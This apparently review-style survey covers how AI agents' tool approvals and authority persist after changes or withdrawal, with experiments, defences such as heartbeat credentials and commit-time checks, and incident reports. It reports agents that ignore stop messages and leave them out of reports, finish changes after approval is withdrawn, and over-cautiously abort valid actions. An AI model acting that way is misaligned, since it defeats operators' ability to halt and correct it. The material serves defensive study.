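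Full pinning produces 807 more questions than pinning the schema alone, all about descriptions or titles. They have some value because an attacker can hide instructions to the model in a description. But such attacks appear to be rare. Kraishan scanned the code of 14,353 servers and found no openly malicious descriptions, though the scan would have missed disguised ones, so almost all of the 807 questions would probably be false alarms. A client could instead scan each new description and alert the user only if it looks suspicious.

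The 645 questions, spread over 21 months and 39 servers, average about four a month for someone who uses five of the servers. The true number could be higher, because the study covered at most 20 releases of each package. Asking once per update instead of once per tool would reduce the number of questions. For example, one server for automating mobile phones added two file-path arguments to 37 of its tools, and a user could reasonably answer for all 37 at once. Ameur and colleagues warn that even 645 questions may lead users to approve without reading, but they did not test the rule on users.

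This pilot study is better evidence that such widenings occur than of how common they are. It covered official reference servers and popular third-party ones, all of which run on the user's own machine. The widenings were also concentrated: of the 84 changes in which an argument's name suggested that it was important, 62 came from two packages and none from the official servers. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the packages, the share of compatible changes that widened something ranged from 56% to 86%.

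### Whether agent software asks again

Ameur and colleagues also surveyed eight products. For the four they could run, they built a server that changed a file-reading tool mid-session. The new version was no longer confined to one folder and accepted a web address as an extra argument, but its name and description stayed the same.

| Product | Evidence | What happens when a tool's inputs widen |
|---|---|---|
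| MCP's TypeScript and Python development kits | Tested | The kit sends the wider call without asking |
| Vercel AI SDK, a development kit | Tested | The same, unless the developer turns on a check that reports any change |
| mcp-scan, a security scanner | Tested | No warning, because it compares only descriptions |
| VS Code, a code editor | Source code | The approval survives, because it is tied to the tool's name |
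| Claude Code | Documentation | Permission rules match the tool's name |
| Claude Desktop and Cursor | Documentation | Not determinable |

None of the eight products, counting the two MCP kits separately, asked for approval again after a tool update in a test, or had code or documentation that provided for it. Other companies build agents from the development kits, so the kits' makers can argue that the application should ask, but then the application's developer has to know this. mcp-scan's makers have since removed even its comparison of tool descriptions.

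By default, much agent software does not require approval for ordinary tool calls, so there is none to renew when a tool changes. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traced what happens to such a call in 41 open-source applications and development kits. By default, 32 had no approval step, and only seven prompted the user before ordinary calls.

When users do approve a tool, many choose "always allow", which covers every later call to it. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) replayed 50 real sessions by six developers, with 1,435 tool calls. In 291 of the calls, the agent went beyond what the user had agreed to, for example by moving from one project to another. An "always allow" setting would have stopped none of them, because it does not depend on a call's arguments. For the same reason, it would cover a new argument, such as Desktop Commander's "shell", as soon as an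 update added it.

Asking before every risky call would avoid outdated approvals. Yao and colleagues paired destructive tools, such as ones that delete files, with 25 applications and found that 60.7% of the pairs had no enforced human approval. If every application prompted unless a tool's publisher had marked it as safe, that share would fall to 5.4%. But among tools that only looked destructive, the share of pairs with a prompt would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%. A prompt also helps the user little if the tool's code has changed, since the call looks the same as before.

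### New code behind the same definition

*Beyond Prompt Injection* (Kan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agent frameworks, including Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. In all seven, a tool could keep the permissions a user had granted it after its code changed. Some frameworks asked the user to confirm individual calls, but did not prompt anyone to examine the new code. The researchers wrote the test tools themselves, so the results do not show how often anyone exploits this.

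Comparing definitions cannot detect such a change. Ameur and colleagues tested one against their own rule, a compatibility test, and pinning, and it got past all three.

Keeping a tool at the same version does not guarantee that its behaviour stays the same either. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sent identical requests to 59 real tools over eleven weeks. Seven tools gave different answers even though their recorded versions had not changed. Three were weather tools, whose answers changed with the weather. The answers from a tool that recommends Amazon documentation drifted further over time, and by day 55 they had reached the maximum on the researchers' scale of difference. The other three tools changed when the researchers reinstalled the same versions, because these tools depended on a software library whose version was not fixed. Nothing suggested that any of the seven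 changes was malicious.

Chen and colleagues propose using such test requests as a safeguard. A client records a trusted tool's answers and later checks whether the tool still gives them. In a trial with deliberately altered tools, this cut the tasks affected by wrong data from 15 of 16 to nine. The remaining errors came from two tools whose test requests did not trigger the altered behaviour. The method also cannot detect a tool that gives the right answer while copying the data elsewhere. Because each test runs the tool, a shop could test a refund tool this way only in a copy of the system that pays no real money.

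### Matching remedies to changes

| Remedy | New description | Wider inputs | New code, same definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep-or-suspend rule | Keeps the approval | Suspends the tool | Keeps the approval |
| Signed definitions | Asks again | Asks again | Asks again only if the publisher declares a change |
| Hash of code and dependencies | Reveals a change in the package | Reveals a change in the package | Reveals a change, for local tools |
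| Provenance records | Confirm the package's origin | Confirm the package's origin | Confirm the package's origin |
| Run-time limits | Limit the damage | Limit the damage | Limit the damage, except from false answers |

*ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) proposes that publishers sign every tool definition and give it a version number. The client checks the signature and stores a hash of what the user approved. It asks for approval again when a new version arrives or when the content changes under the old number. This would catch every change that full pinning catches, but would prompt the user at least as often. Unlike pinning, it can also expose an impostor who copies a trusted tool's definition, because the impostor cannot produce the signature. However, signing works only if publishers adopt the scheme and protect their keys, whereas a client can pin definitions without anyone's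 cooperation.

Bhatt and colleagues let the publisher include a hash of the tool's API contract, a formal description of the requests and responses that the underlying service handles, to cover changes behind the tool's definition. The hash reveals changes to the contract, but not changes in the service's behavior that leave the contract the same. For example, a courier company could keep the same contract and start returning false delivery dates. A dishonest publisher, or a thief with the publisher's key, can also sign a harmful version.

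Kan and colleagues argue that an approval should apply to the exact code someone reviewed. The client would hash the code together with all its dependencies and require a new review if the hash changed. This would have detected the library that changed when Chen and colleagues reinstalled their tools. However, a new hash doesn't show whether an update fixes a security flaw or steals data, and holding every update for review also delays security fixes.

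The amount of change in an update does not reliably distinguish harmful updates from legitimate ones. Kan and colleagues compared three harmful updates with 40 legitimate ones, using a hash that measures how similar two files are. A limit loose enough to accept all the legitimate updates also accepted two of the harmful ones, and one strict enough to block all three harmful updates also blocked 22 legitimate ones. Automated code review stopped some harmful updates but not all. Running each update in isolation and observing its behaviour was more effective, but it took almost two minutes per check in one test and could reveal only behaviour that the run happened to trigger.

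Provenance records are signed statements about who published a package and how it was built. They help if an attacker swaps in a different package on its way to the user, as has happened in attacks on ordinary software, but not if the harmful code comes from the real publisher through the usual process.

Limits on what a tool can do when it runs apply whether or not anyone detects a change in the tool. If a courier-tracking tool can contact only the courier company, a new version cannot send customers' addresses directly to an advertiser. If Desktop Commander can reach only one folder, the agent's choice of shell matters less. These limits have to be narrow to be useful, but some tools need broad access. They also cannot stop a tool from misusing a connection it is allowed to make.

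Hashes and sandboxes also require the code to run on a machine that the user controls. If the courier company runs the tool on its own servers, the shop can still pin the server's address, which would flag moves like those Kraishan counted. It can also withhold any data or credentials that the tool doesn't need. To guard against false answers, the shop can require a second source before the agent pays a large refund.

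## Experiments with agents whose authority has ended

When somebody withdraws an agent's authority halfway through a task, the agent might stop, carry on, or look for another way to finish. In 2026 several researchers staged such withdrawals and recorded both what the agents tried to do and which actions took effect. The actions that took effect matter more for security, because a forbidden request does no harm if the service refuses it.

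### Asking a running agent to stop

In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) had agents run a routine health check on a server. Partway through, they received a message telling them to issue no further commands. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two older OpenAI models, did not stop in any of 40 runs. When the message came at the end of a command's output, they never mentioned it in their final reports. When it came as a message in the conversation, they acknowledged it every time but still finished the check, running about 2.5 more commands on average. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 runs on the same server.

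These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about current models. But an operator whose stop message is acknowledged cannot assume that the agent has stopped.

Munirathinam also tested a program that watches the output of an agent's tools and ends the agent's run as soon as a stop message appears. It worked in all 120 runs across six models, while the same models stopped on their own in 23% of runs. Munirathinam points out that the program was almost certain to work because the agent never gets another turn. To use it, the operator must control the software that runs the agent. That software's own stop functions are not always reliable. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six agent frameworks and found that in every one, an action could still take effect after a pause, cancellation or timeout that should have prevented it.

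### Heartbeat credentials

An operator who shuts down one agent may leave its helpers running with credentials of their own. Deochake (2026), in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, proposes that a helper's credential should work only while the parent agent keeps vouching for it:

1. The parent creates a key and a credential for each child. The credential is tied to a separate key with which the parent signs heartbeats, and verifiers store the public half of that key in advance.
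2. Every ten seconds, the parent signs a heartbeat, a short statement containing the number of the current ten-second period, and sends it to its children.
3. When a child wants to use a service, the verifier sends it a random number. The child signs this number together with its latest heartbeat.
4. The verifier uses its own clock to check that the heartbeat is at most three periods old. It then checks the parent's signature, the link between parent and child, and the child's signature.
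5. If the operator shuts the parent down, the heartbeats stop, and verifiers soon refuse every child.

The verifier does not have to contact anyone in step 4, so the method works even if the network between the verifier and the operator has failed.

Suppose the parent signs a heartbeat at 12:00:00. It belongs to the period that ends at 12:00:10, and the verifier accepts it during that period and the next three, until 12:00:40. If the operator shuts the parent down just after 12:00:00, the children can keep working for 40 seconds. If the shutdown comes just before 12:00:10, they have 30 seconds. The general limit is:

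exposure after shutdown ≤ maximum age + heartbeat interval + clock error

With a maximum age of 30 seconds and an interval of 10 seconds, a verifier could accept a child for up to 40 seconds plus the clock error, or 45 seconds if its clock is five seconds slow. Deochake measured 39.2 seconds with these settings.

In a live test, Deochake killed the agent coordinating five GPT-4o-mini workers while they were continuously making tool calls. With one-hour tokens, the workers made 175 further calls in 44.7 seconds, and their tokens would have worked for almost another hour. With heartbeats, they made 48 further calls in 11.9 seconds and none after that. This test used faster settings, with a limit of 20 seconds.

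The result did not depend on the workers' cooperation. In another test, a worker received planted instructions to ignore authentication errors and keep going. It tried ten more calls after the heartbeats had expired, and the verifier refused all ten. In a four-level hierarchy of 49 agents, shutting down the top agent ended the other 48 agents' access within 16 seconds.

### Examining the heartbeat results

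Deochake reports a 90-fold improvement over OAuth, which is 3,600 seconds divided by 40. The size of the improvement therefore depends on the choice of one-hour tokens that nobody revokes. In both arms of the live test, the workers made about four calls a second. At that pace, the alternatives compare as follows:

| What ends the access after shutdown | Longest exposure | Most calls |
|---|---|---|
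| Expiry of a one-hour token | 60 minutes | 14,400 |
| Expiry of a five-minute token, with renewal refused | 5 minutes | 1,200 |
| Heartbeats with a 40-second limit | 40 seconds | 160 |
| A check with the issuer on every call, without caching | Almost none, once the issuer knows | Almost none |

Heartbeats are a 7.5-fold improvement over five-minute tokens. Deochake's comparison lists an exposure of 15 to 60 minutes for token introspection, but that applies only if the verifier relies on old answers or accepts the token when it can't reach the issuer. Heartbeats have the clearest advantage where connections to the issuer are unreliable.

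A heartbeat is in effect a credential with a very short lifetime, and access ends because renewal stops. An issuer could achieve the same limit by giving each child a new 40-second token every ten seconds, but for 1,000 children it would have to create 100 tokens a second. Heartbeats take less work because the parent signs once per interval, however many children it has. As with leases, the limit doesn't include the time it takes to notice a problem.

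Deochake suggests giving the tokens a lifetime of 24 hours, since the heartbeats control when access ends. Like Microsoft's approach, this combines longer-lived tokens with faster revocation, and it has the same weakness. A service that accepts the token but doesn't check heartbeats would keep giving the child agent access until the token expires.

Lost messages can cause verifiers to refuse children that are still authorized. In a simulation of 100 children over 100 intervals, losing 10% of heartbeats caused 0.15% of legitimate requests to be refused. Deochake explains the low rate by noting that a child has to miss four heartbeats in a row, which has a probability of 0.01% at 10% loss. That is well below 0.15%, so most of the refusals probably came from children that missed their first heartbeat and had nothing to present. But real network failures tend to block many messages in a row,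 and an interruption of more than 40 seconds would stop every child, including those in the middle of useful work.

The parent can reduce these refusals by signing some heartbeats in advance. In the simulation, signing three in advance cut the refusal rate from 0.15% to 0.01%. But children could also use these heartbeats after a shutdown. By the arithmetic above, three extra heartbeats raise the limit from 40 seconds to 70, unless the operator tells every verifier to stop trusting the parent's key. Sending each heartbeat by two routes reduced refusals just as much without raising the limit.

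The scheme offers much less protection if someone steals the parent's heartbeat key. The thief can sign new heartbeats indefinitely, so shutting down the parent no longer stops its children. The operator then has to notify every verifier, which is the ordinary revocation that heartbeats were meant to avoid. Deochake proposes keeping the key in secure hardware that signs without revealing it. As with key-bound tokens, this prevents copying but not misuse by an attacker who controls the parent's software. The parent's main identity key needs the same protection, because the design derives the heartbeat key and the children's keys from it.

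Ending one child's access is harder than ending every child's. Deochake proposes that the parent stop sending heartbeats to that child, but all children receive the same heartbeat, so an excluded child can continue if a sibling gives it a copy. In one of the proposed delivery methods, children pass heartbeats to each other.

### Ending one permission while the agent keeps working

Often the agent should keep working and lose only a permission it no longer needs. In *Lingering Authority*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) built a monitor called Portico to do this. The operator states in advance which permissions a coding task may use, when the agent may receive them, and which events mark the end of each subtask. When a subtask ends, Portico removes that subtask's permissions from the list the agent sees and refuses any attempt to use them again.

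A comparison system gave the agent the same permissions at the same moments but never revoked them. The two systems performed equally well on the tasks, and their decisions were identical until a subtask closed. After that, Portico refused all ten attempts to reuse a permission, while the comparison system allowed all ten. This difference follows from the design, but the equal task performance suggests that revoking permissions when a subtask closed did not make the agents less effective. Portico still needs a trusted source to report that a subtask has closed.

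### Approvals that did not match what ran

Portico and heartbeats assume that a permission describes what the agent will do with it. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, reviewed 17 security advisories about three agent products and found that this often failed. In 12 of them, nothing had changed between the approval and the action. The product simply ran something the approval did not cover, such as a command with arguments that the approval screen had left out. In the other five, the approval survived a change:

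| Product | What the user or policy had approved | What changed before it ran |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor, a code editor | An MCP server's entry in a settings file | The command in that entry |
| OpenClaw, an agent that runs commands | A script | The script's contents |
| OpenClaw | A command | The program that the command's name pointed to |
| OpenClaw | A working folder | The location that a link in its place pointed to |
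| OpenClaw | An action waiting in a queue | The policy, which had become stricter |

MITRE's *CVE-2025-54136* (2025) describes how an attacker with write access to a shared code repository could exploit the Cursor flaw by adding a harmless server entry, waiting for a colleague to approve it, and then replacing its command with a malicious one. Cursor gave no warning and did not ask for approval again. GitLab's *GHSA-8g75-q649-6pv6* (2026) describes the same trick with an OpenClaw script, where the approved command was unchanged but the file it ran had new contents.

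The case of the queued action is the closest to ordinary revocation. According to GitLab's *GHSA-wj55-88gf-x564* (2026), OpenClaw did not check queued actions against the current policy when it delivered them, so a permission could outlast the rule that allowed it. This is a real case of the problem Shajari illustrated with a trading order and an authority epoch.

The vendors have fixed all 17 flaws, mostly by checking one more fact when the action runs. The review does not show how common such flaws are. Santos-Grueiro counted only advisories that described a specific approval, a lasting effect and a fixed version. Thirteen of them concern OpenClaw, which may reflect how closely people have examined it.

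### Withdrawing authority during a task

To see how agents respond when their authority changes, Santos-Grueiro gave five models 18 tasks on local services, such as updating a ticket. The instructions allowed the agent to make a change only while its approval, and the conditions behind that approval, still held. The agent read the relevant records, prepared the change and submitted it. After the agent first prepared or submitted a change, the owner withdrew the approval or changed one of the conditions.

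Each task ran with two different changes, giving 36 runs per model under each of three arrangements:

- In the silent runs, nobody told the agent about the change.
- In the notice runs, a factual notice came with the result of the preparation.
- In the status runs, the agent had a tool for checking whether its authority still held.

The table shows how many runs without a protective check ended with an unauthorized completion, meaning that the agent finished the task by making a change it no longer had authority to make.

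| Model | Silent | Notice | Status tool | Runs in which the agent used the status tool after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 | 34 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 | 12 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 | 13 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 | 6 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 | 0 of 36 |

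The silent results make the agents look worse than they should, because in 22 of the 36 runs the agent could not have discovered the change. Finishing the task in those runs was unauthorized however careful the agent was. In the other 14, the agent could have discovered the change by reading the records again. GPT-5.6 Sol made an unauthorized change in eight of those 14 runs, Sonnet in nine, Qwen in 11 and Gemma in 13. Fable did so in six of the 11 for which it has results.

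Notices worked much better than the status tool for every model except GPT-5.6 Sol, which almost always used the tool. The other models often didn't use it to check whether their authority had changed. An operator who can send a notice should therefore not rely on the agent to check.

However, a notice can only help if it arrives before the agent submits the change. Twelve of Qwen's 15 unauthorized completions happened because it submitted the change together with the preparation, before any notice could reach it. Qwen and Gemma are much smaller models than the other three, and the study cannot separate the effect of size from differences in how each model handles tools.

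Fable has fewer results because Anthropic's interface refused 107 of its 288 service runs, classifying them as possible cybersecurity misuse. Refusals were about as common in runs without a withdrawal as in runs with one. But they removed every run of three tasks and none of six others, so Fable's rates are not directly comparable with those of the other models.

Even a count of zero in 36 runs leaves some uncertainty. The study's 95% interval extends to 10% for Sonnet after a notice and to 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The tasks were also artificial, and their instructions stated the rule. Agents whose instructions never mention withdrawn approvals might act on a notice less often.

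A simpler test shows that a model can also make few unauthorized changes because it is too cautious. Santos-Grueiro gave each model a prepared action along with the result of a validity check and asked it to proceed or abort. GPT-5.6 Sol proceeded with four of 215 invalid actions but aborted all 54 valid ones. Sonnet proceeded with none of the invalid actions and 22 of the valid ones. Qwen proceeded with 207 of the invalid actions and all 54 valid ones.

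Ordinary tests of agents can miss actions taken after authority has ended. τ-bench, a widely used set of customer-service tasks, scores an agent by comparing the final database with the correct one. When Santos-Grueiro withdrew the agent's authority just before its first change to the database, four of the five models still completed all three tasks. They got full marks because the final database was correct and the benchmark had no record that the agent lacked permission to change it.

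### What agents remember about their permissions

An agent notified that authority has been withdrawn still has to work out what the withdrawal affects. Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ResidualAuth* with pairs of cases based on the database problem of alternative support. In both cases, an agent has permission to export data, and its permissions look the same before its manager loses authority. In one case, the permission came only through the manager, so the export must stop, while in the other the agent also has a separate grant from the organisation, so the export may continue.

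Four models answered pairs of cases using a short summary of past events, and a pair counted as correct only if the model got both cases right. With the summary alone, the models got between zero and two of 16 pairs right. When a trusted service also told them whether the agent was currently authorized, they got 15 or 16 right. The comparison is somewhat lopsided because the service supplied the answer. The summaries may also have left out the information needed to tell the two cases apart. In a separate test with GPT-5.6, the two cases in each pair had identical summaries, so no model could have answered both correctly from the summaries alone. With the full history, GPT-5.6 got 30 of 32 pairs right.

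Agents that run for a long time cannot always keep the full history, so Choi and colleagues also had two models maintain their own notes as events arrived. Qwen3.6 answered 57 of 96 pairs correctly from its notes and 94 from an exact record of the grants. Gemma 4 answered 61 correctly from its notes and 88 from the exact record. The exact record would have fitted in the space allowed for the notes, so the space limit did not cause the errors. Some notes omitted a grant that other grants depended on, and sometimes the notes were adequate but the model drew the wrong conclusion.

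Software that stores memories for agents can also hide the fact that a policy has been withdrawn. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, loaded five memory systems with an organisation's withdrawn policy and its replacement. In one scenario, the old policy let a single reviewer approve a software release. Many such systems keep withdrawn records for auditing and mark them as invalid, but the agent normally receives only the text of a record, without the mark.

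Two of the five systems returned both policies. These systems ranked the withdrawn policy above the current one in every scenario, and agents then took the unsafe action in more than 40% of trials. Shen and colleagues built a filter that checks each record when the agent reads it and holds back records that are marked invalid or conflict with their replacement. The filter can't help if the memory system hides the mark and the conflict isn't clear from the text.

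These results support keeping permissions in a record outside the agent and looking them up when the agent acts. Choi and colleagues ran Qwen 128 times with an advisory check against such a record and 128 times with a check that could refuse actions. The model attempted eight unauthorized actions in each set of runs. All eight took effect with the advisory check, and none did when the check could refuse them.

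### Checking authority in the same step as the effect

Even an agent that responds perfectly to notices can act without authority if that authority is withdrawn after it submits a request. LangChain, a popular toolkit for building agents, can pause for a person's approval and then carry out the approved action. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, the owner changed something while such a request was waiting. LangChain ran the action without checking again or giving the model a turn to reconsider, and all 28 of the affected changes took effect without authority.

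The service therefore has to check the agent's authority itself, with no gap between the check and the action like the one in Shajari's trading example. Santos-Grueiro proposes commit-time authorization, in which the service checks authority and makes the change in one indivisible step. For a refund, a database can lock the approval and the order record while it checks the approval and records the refund. The approval can't be withdrawn partway through, so a withdrawal stops the refund only if it comes before this step.

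The service makes the change only if it finds at least one complete justification, in which:

- the approval is still in force
- the facts on which it relied have not changed
- any earlier steps it required are finished
- it covers exactly this action, including the target and the amount
- nobody has cancelled the part of the task that requested it

The same approval must be both in force and based on the current record. Suppose one manager approves a refund when the order record is at version 7. A courier's update then changes the record to version 8, and a second manager approves the refund for version 8 but later withdraws that approval. Only the first approval is still in force, and it relies on an outdated record. A program that checks the two conditions separately could count the first approval as in force and the second as up to date, then pay a refund that nobody currently approves.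 Santos-Grueiro produced this error only in constructed cases, and none of the 17 advisories describes it.

If two approvals cover the same refund and one is withdrawn, the other still authorizes the refund. Computer-checked proofs show that a service following these rules never makes an unauthorized change, provided every protected change goes through the check, the policy lists every fact that matters, and the parties that supply the facts are honest.

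A policy can also make approvals depend on too much. In one version of the LangChain tests, each approval depended on the whole ticket, so the service refused three or four changes per model because a field the agent had never read had been updated. All five models also invalidated one of their own approvals by submitting together two changes that a person had approved for the same version of a ticket. The first change created a new version, so the service refused the second.

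### Reservations between two services

A single database can lock the approval and the order together, but another service often holds the approval. Santos-Grueiro compared several ways of handling that case in 300 runs, using an approval service and a separate ticket service. The language model only copied a prepared request, so the results depend on the checks, not on the model's judgement.

| Check | Withdrawal before the check | Withdrawal after the check |
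|---|---|---|
| None | Change goes through | Change goes through |
| The ticket's version only | Change goes through | Change goes through |
| A second look at both services, followed by the change | Refused | Change goes through |
| Single-use reservation | Refused | Refused |

Every method allowed the change when the agent had a valid approval, including a new one that replaced a withdrawn one.

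A single-use reservation moves a small amount of authority from one service to the other. For a refund, it would work like this:

1. The approval service checks that the manager's approval covers this refund and is still in force.
2. It issues a reservation that names the exact refund, the version of the order record, an expiry time and a unique number.
3. The payment service checks the reservation, marks its number as used and pays the refund, all in one step.

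The payment service does not have to contact the approval service in step 3. The reservation expires, and the agent can use it only once.

It also leaves a short period in which a refund can go through after its approval has been withdrawn. If the manager withdraws her approval one second after the approval service issues a ten-second reservation, the refund can still go through for another nine seconds. This delay can last no longer than the reservation's lifetime plus an allowance for differences between the two services' clocks. The table above doesn't show the delay because every withdrawal in those runs came before the approval service issued a reservation. In a separate scripted test, a reservation still worked after its approval had been withdrawn, and stopped working once it expired. Removing the delay would require a way to cancel reservations or a step that both services carry out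 together.

Reservations can be very short if the services respond quickly. When the two services ran on separate cloud machines in one data-centre zone, at least 99.69% of changes to separate records finished within a 300-millisecond reservation, and about 97% finished within 100 milliseconds. When one busy program handled requests for sixteen workers, the typical wait grew to 342 milliseconds, and almost every 100-millisecond reservation expired unused. An operator would have to measure such delays before choosing a lifetime. Longer lifetimes do not help when sixteen workers try to change the same record, because the first change creates a new version and invalidates the other fifteen reservations.

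An agent can make any number of calls during forty seconds of heartbeat exposure, but only one specific change during a 300-millisecond reservation. Reservations are therefore better suited to refunds, but every service involved must support them. Heartbeats need only an extra check on each token, so they are more practical for ordinary lookups.

### What agents do after a refusal

In the protected runs, where the service checked authority at the moment of the change, no agent made an unauthorized change. This was guaranteed because the service and the scoring program applied the same rule. In 42 of each agent's 108 protected runs with a change, the agent could regain authority, for example by reading the new version of a record and preparing the change again. GPT-5.6 Sol completed the task with authority in 30 of these 42 runs, Fable in 29, Gemma in 27, Sonnet in 16 and Qwen in nine. Fable's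 other 13 runs ended in refusals by Anthropic's interface. Sonnet was as careful as GPT-5.6 Sol after a notice but recovered about half as often.

Santos-Grueiro also tested longer coding tasks using OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. Each agent fixed an old bug in Requests, a Python library, tested its fix and published it to a production branch. In some runs, the owner withdrew approval for production after the agent had read that approval. Under the instructions, an agent without production approval was to publish to a staging branch instead, for which it had separate approval. The table covers GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable and Sonnet, with 12 runs in each condition.

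| Condition | Result |
|---|---|
| Approval in force, checked at publication | All 12 published to production |
| Approval withdrawn silently, checked at publication | 11 published to staging and one stopped |
| Approval withdrawn visibly, checked at publication | All 12 published to staging |
| Approval withdrawn silently, not checked at publication | All 12 published to production without authority |

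Every fix passed its tests, including the fixes that agents published without authority, so the tests alone would not have revealed the problem. After the silent withdrawals, no agent checked its status before trying to publish, although the instructions gave a command for this. The check at publication protected production, and the refusal prompted the agents to use staging.

Qwen and Gemma published anything in only two of their 32 coding runs, mostly because they ran out of steps or made errors. Their failure to publish after a withdrawal is therefore not evidence that they had noticed the withdrawal.

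The LangChain tests better show how the models react to being refused. After a refusal in the owner-change cases, the four larger models always read the current record first, and in 20 runs they then made 19 authorized changes. Qwen tended to send the same request again. Repeating a refused request is harmless when the service checks every attempt, but an agent that does this would get refused requests through any service that allows them when its check is unavailable.

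## Incident reports and surveys of organisations

Researchers decide when an agent's authority ends in an experiment, but a company whose credentials are stolen has to work out from its logs when the thief started using them. The best-documented cases of 2025 and 2026 involve companies that held credentials for many customers, so one theft could give the thief access to the systems of hundreds of other organisations.

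### Salesloft Drift, August 2025

Salesloft sells sales software, including Drift, an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites. Many companies had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they keep customer records, and Drift held OAuth tokens for these connections. According to The Record's *Salesloft*, an attacker had access to Salesloft's GitHub account from March to June 2025, and also got into Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens. CyberScoop pointed out that Salesloft had not explained how the attacker got into the cloud environment. Salesloft has also not said when the tokens were stolen, so it is unclear how long the attacker had them before the first known misuse.

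The later dates come from *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which reports Google's investigation, and from Cloudflare (2025), one of the victims.

| Date in 2025 (UTC where a time is given) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 August | First known misuse of the tokens at any Salesforce customer |
| 12 August, 22:14 | The attacker logs in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account |
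| 17 August, 11:11–11:15 | The attacker exports the text of Cloudflare's support cases, then deletes the export job |
| 18 August | Last misuse at Salesforce customers that Google had dated |
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke all of Drift's access and refresh tokens for Salesforce |
| 23 August | Cloudflare learns that the breach affects it |
| 28 August | Google confirms that the attacker also used Drift's email tokens, and revokes them |

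In its notice of 20 August, Salesloft said it had detected a security issue that day. If so, it took at least twelve days to discover the theft and less than a day to revoke the tokens. By then the attacker had held Cloudflare's data for three days. In the notice, Salesloft asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce but, as Krebs on Security (2025) observed, did not mention that anyone had stolen tokens. Cloudflare had no reason to connect the notice with its own records until Salesforce and Salesloft contacted it on 23 August.

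Google told The Hacker News that it knew of more than 700 "potentially impacted" organisations (*Salesloft OAuth Breach via Drift AI*, 2025). One of its analysts later told The Record that there were at least 700 victims. Neither statement gives the number of organisations whose data the attacker copied.

The attacker searched the stolen records for more credentials, including Amazon Web Services (AWS) keys, passwords and access tokens for Snowflake, a data-storage service. Cloudflare searched its own stolen support cases and found 104 Cloudflare API tokens. It replaced them between 26 and 29 August and found no sign of misuse. Revoking Drift's tokens on 20 August did not revoke these 104, which stayed usable for at least nine days after the export.

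The first response was also too narrow, because Salesloft initially believed that only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce were at risk. Drift's email tokens therefore stayed valid for 19 days after their first known misuse on 9 August, when the attacker used them to read a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.

### Gainsight, November 2025

Gainsight sells software for managing customer relationships, and it too connects to Salesforce. According to AppOmni's *Security Advisory* (2025), Salesforce announced on the evening of 19 November 2025 that it had detected unusual activity involving Gainsight's applications. It revoked their active access and refresh tokens and removed the applications from its marketplace. TechRepublic's *Salesforce Confirms New Breach Linked to Gainsight Apps* (2025) quotes Salesforce as saying that the activity "may have enabled unauthorized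 access" to some customers' data.

Salesforce could disconnect Gainsight's products without waiting for Gainsight's customers to act, because the tokens worked only as long as Salesforce accepted them. The interruption affected customers the attacker had never touched. Briefly's *Gainsight Expands Impacted Customer List Following Salesforce Security Alert* lists five interrupted products, including Gainsight's customer-success, community and training software. Another of the five, Staircase, was unaffected by the attack, and Salesforce disconnected it only as a precaution.

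On 21 November, Nudge Security (2025) reported that Gainsight knew of three affected organisations. Salesforce then added to its list of victims, though Gainsight's chief executive said that only a handful of customers had data affected. Salesforce did not know who the victims were when it disconnected everyone, and the growing list suggests that disconnecting only the first three would have left others exposed.

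How much this helped is unclear. Microsoft's *Defending SaaS based applications against ShinyHunters OAuth abuse* (2026) says the attackers kept access to several customers' Salesforce data, but gives only the month of the campaign. Without the date of first misuse, nobody can calculate the exposure window or compare it with Drift's.

### LiteLLM, May to October 2026

LiteLLM is an open-source package that lets programs call many language models through one interface. Its developers also ran an experimental platform where agents proposed code changes on GitHub. An attacker used the platform's master key to reach LiteLLM's release system, after which the package itself became dangerous. The times below come from Wang (2026), *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*; The Hacker News (2026), *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens*; and Martin (2026), *Popular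 AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*.

| Time in 2026 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 May | A settings file containing the master key goes into a public repository. LiteLLM soon overwrites it and decides to revoke the key, but nobody does |
| 10 October | An attacker uses the key to enter the agent platform and takes a GitHub token belonging to the organisation's owner, then two engineers' tokens |
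| 21 October, 10:08–11:08 | The attacker disables protections on the release system and points it at a lookalike repository |
| 11:39 | The release system publishes version 1.107.0, which contains malware that steals credentials |
| 12:06 | A researcher at the security company Upwind reports the attack |
| Shortly before 13:00 | LiteLLM learns of the malicious release |
| 13:23 | PyPI, the main package site for Python, quarantines it |
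| 14:20 | LiteLLM finishes removing the Docker versions |
| By about 16:10 | The attacker is trying AWS logins stolen from LiteLLM's users |

LiteLLM noticed the leak quickly and rightly decided to revoke the key, but the key still worked 136 days later because the decision had not been carried out. Overwriting the file could not stop anyone who had already copied the key from using it.

The agents on the platform needed only to propose code changes, but their GitHub token carried the owner's full authority over every repository. GitHub also treated the token as having passed the owner's two-factor sign-in, so it did not ask for a second factor before sensitive changes. LiteLLM normally required a special account, locked to a device in its office, to approve each release. That week it let any two engineers trigger and approve a release, and the attacker held two engineers' tokens. Wang notes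 that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the approval rule anyway.

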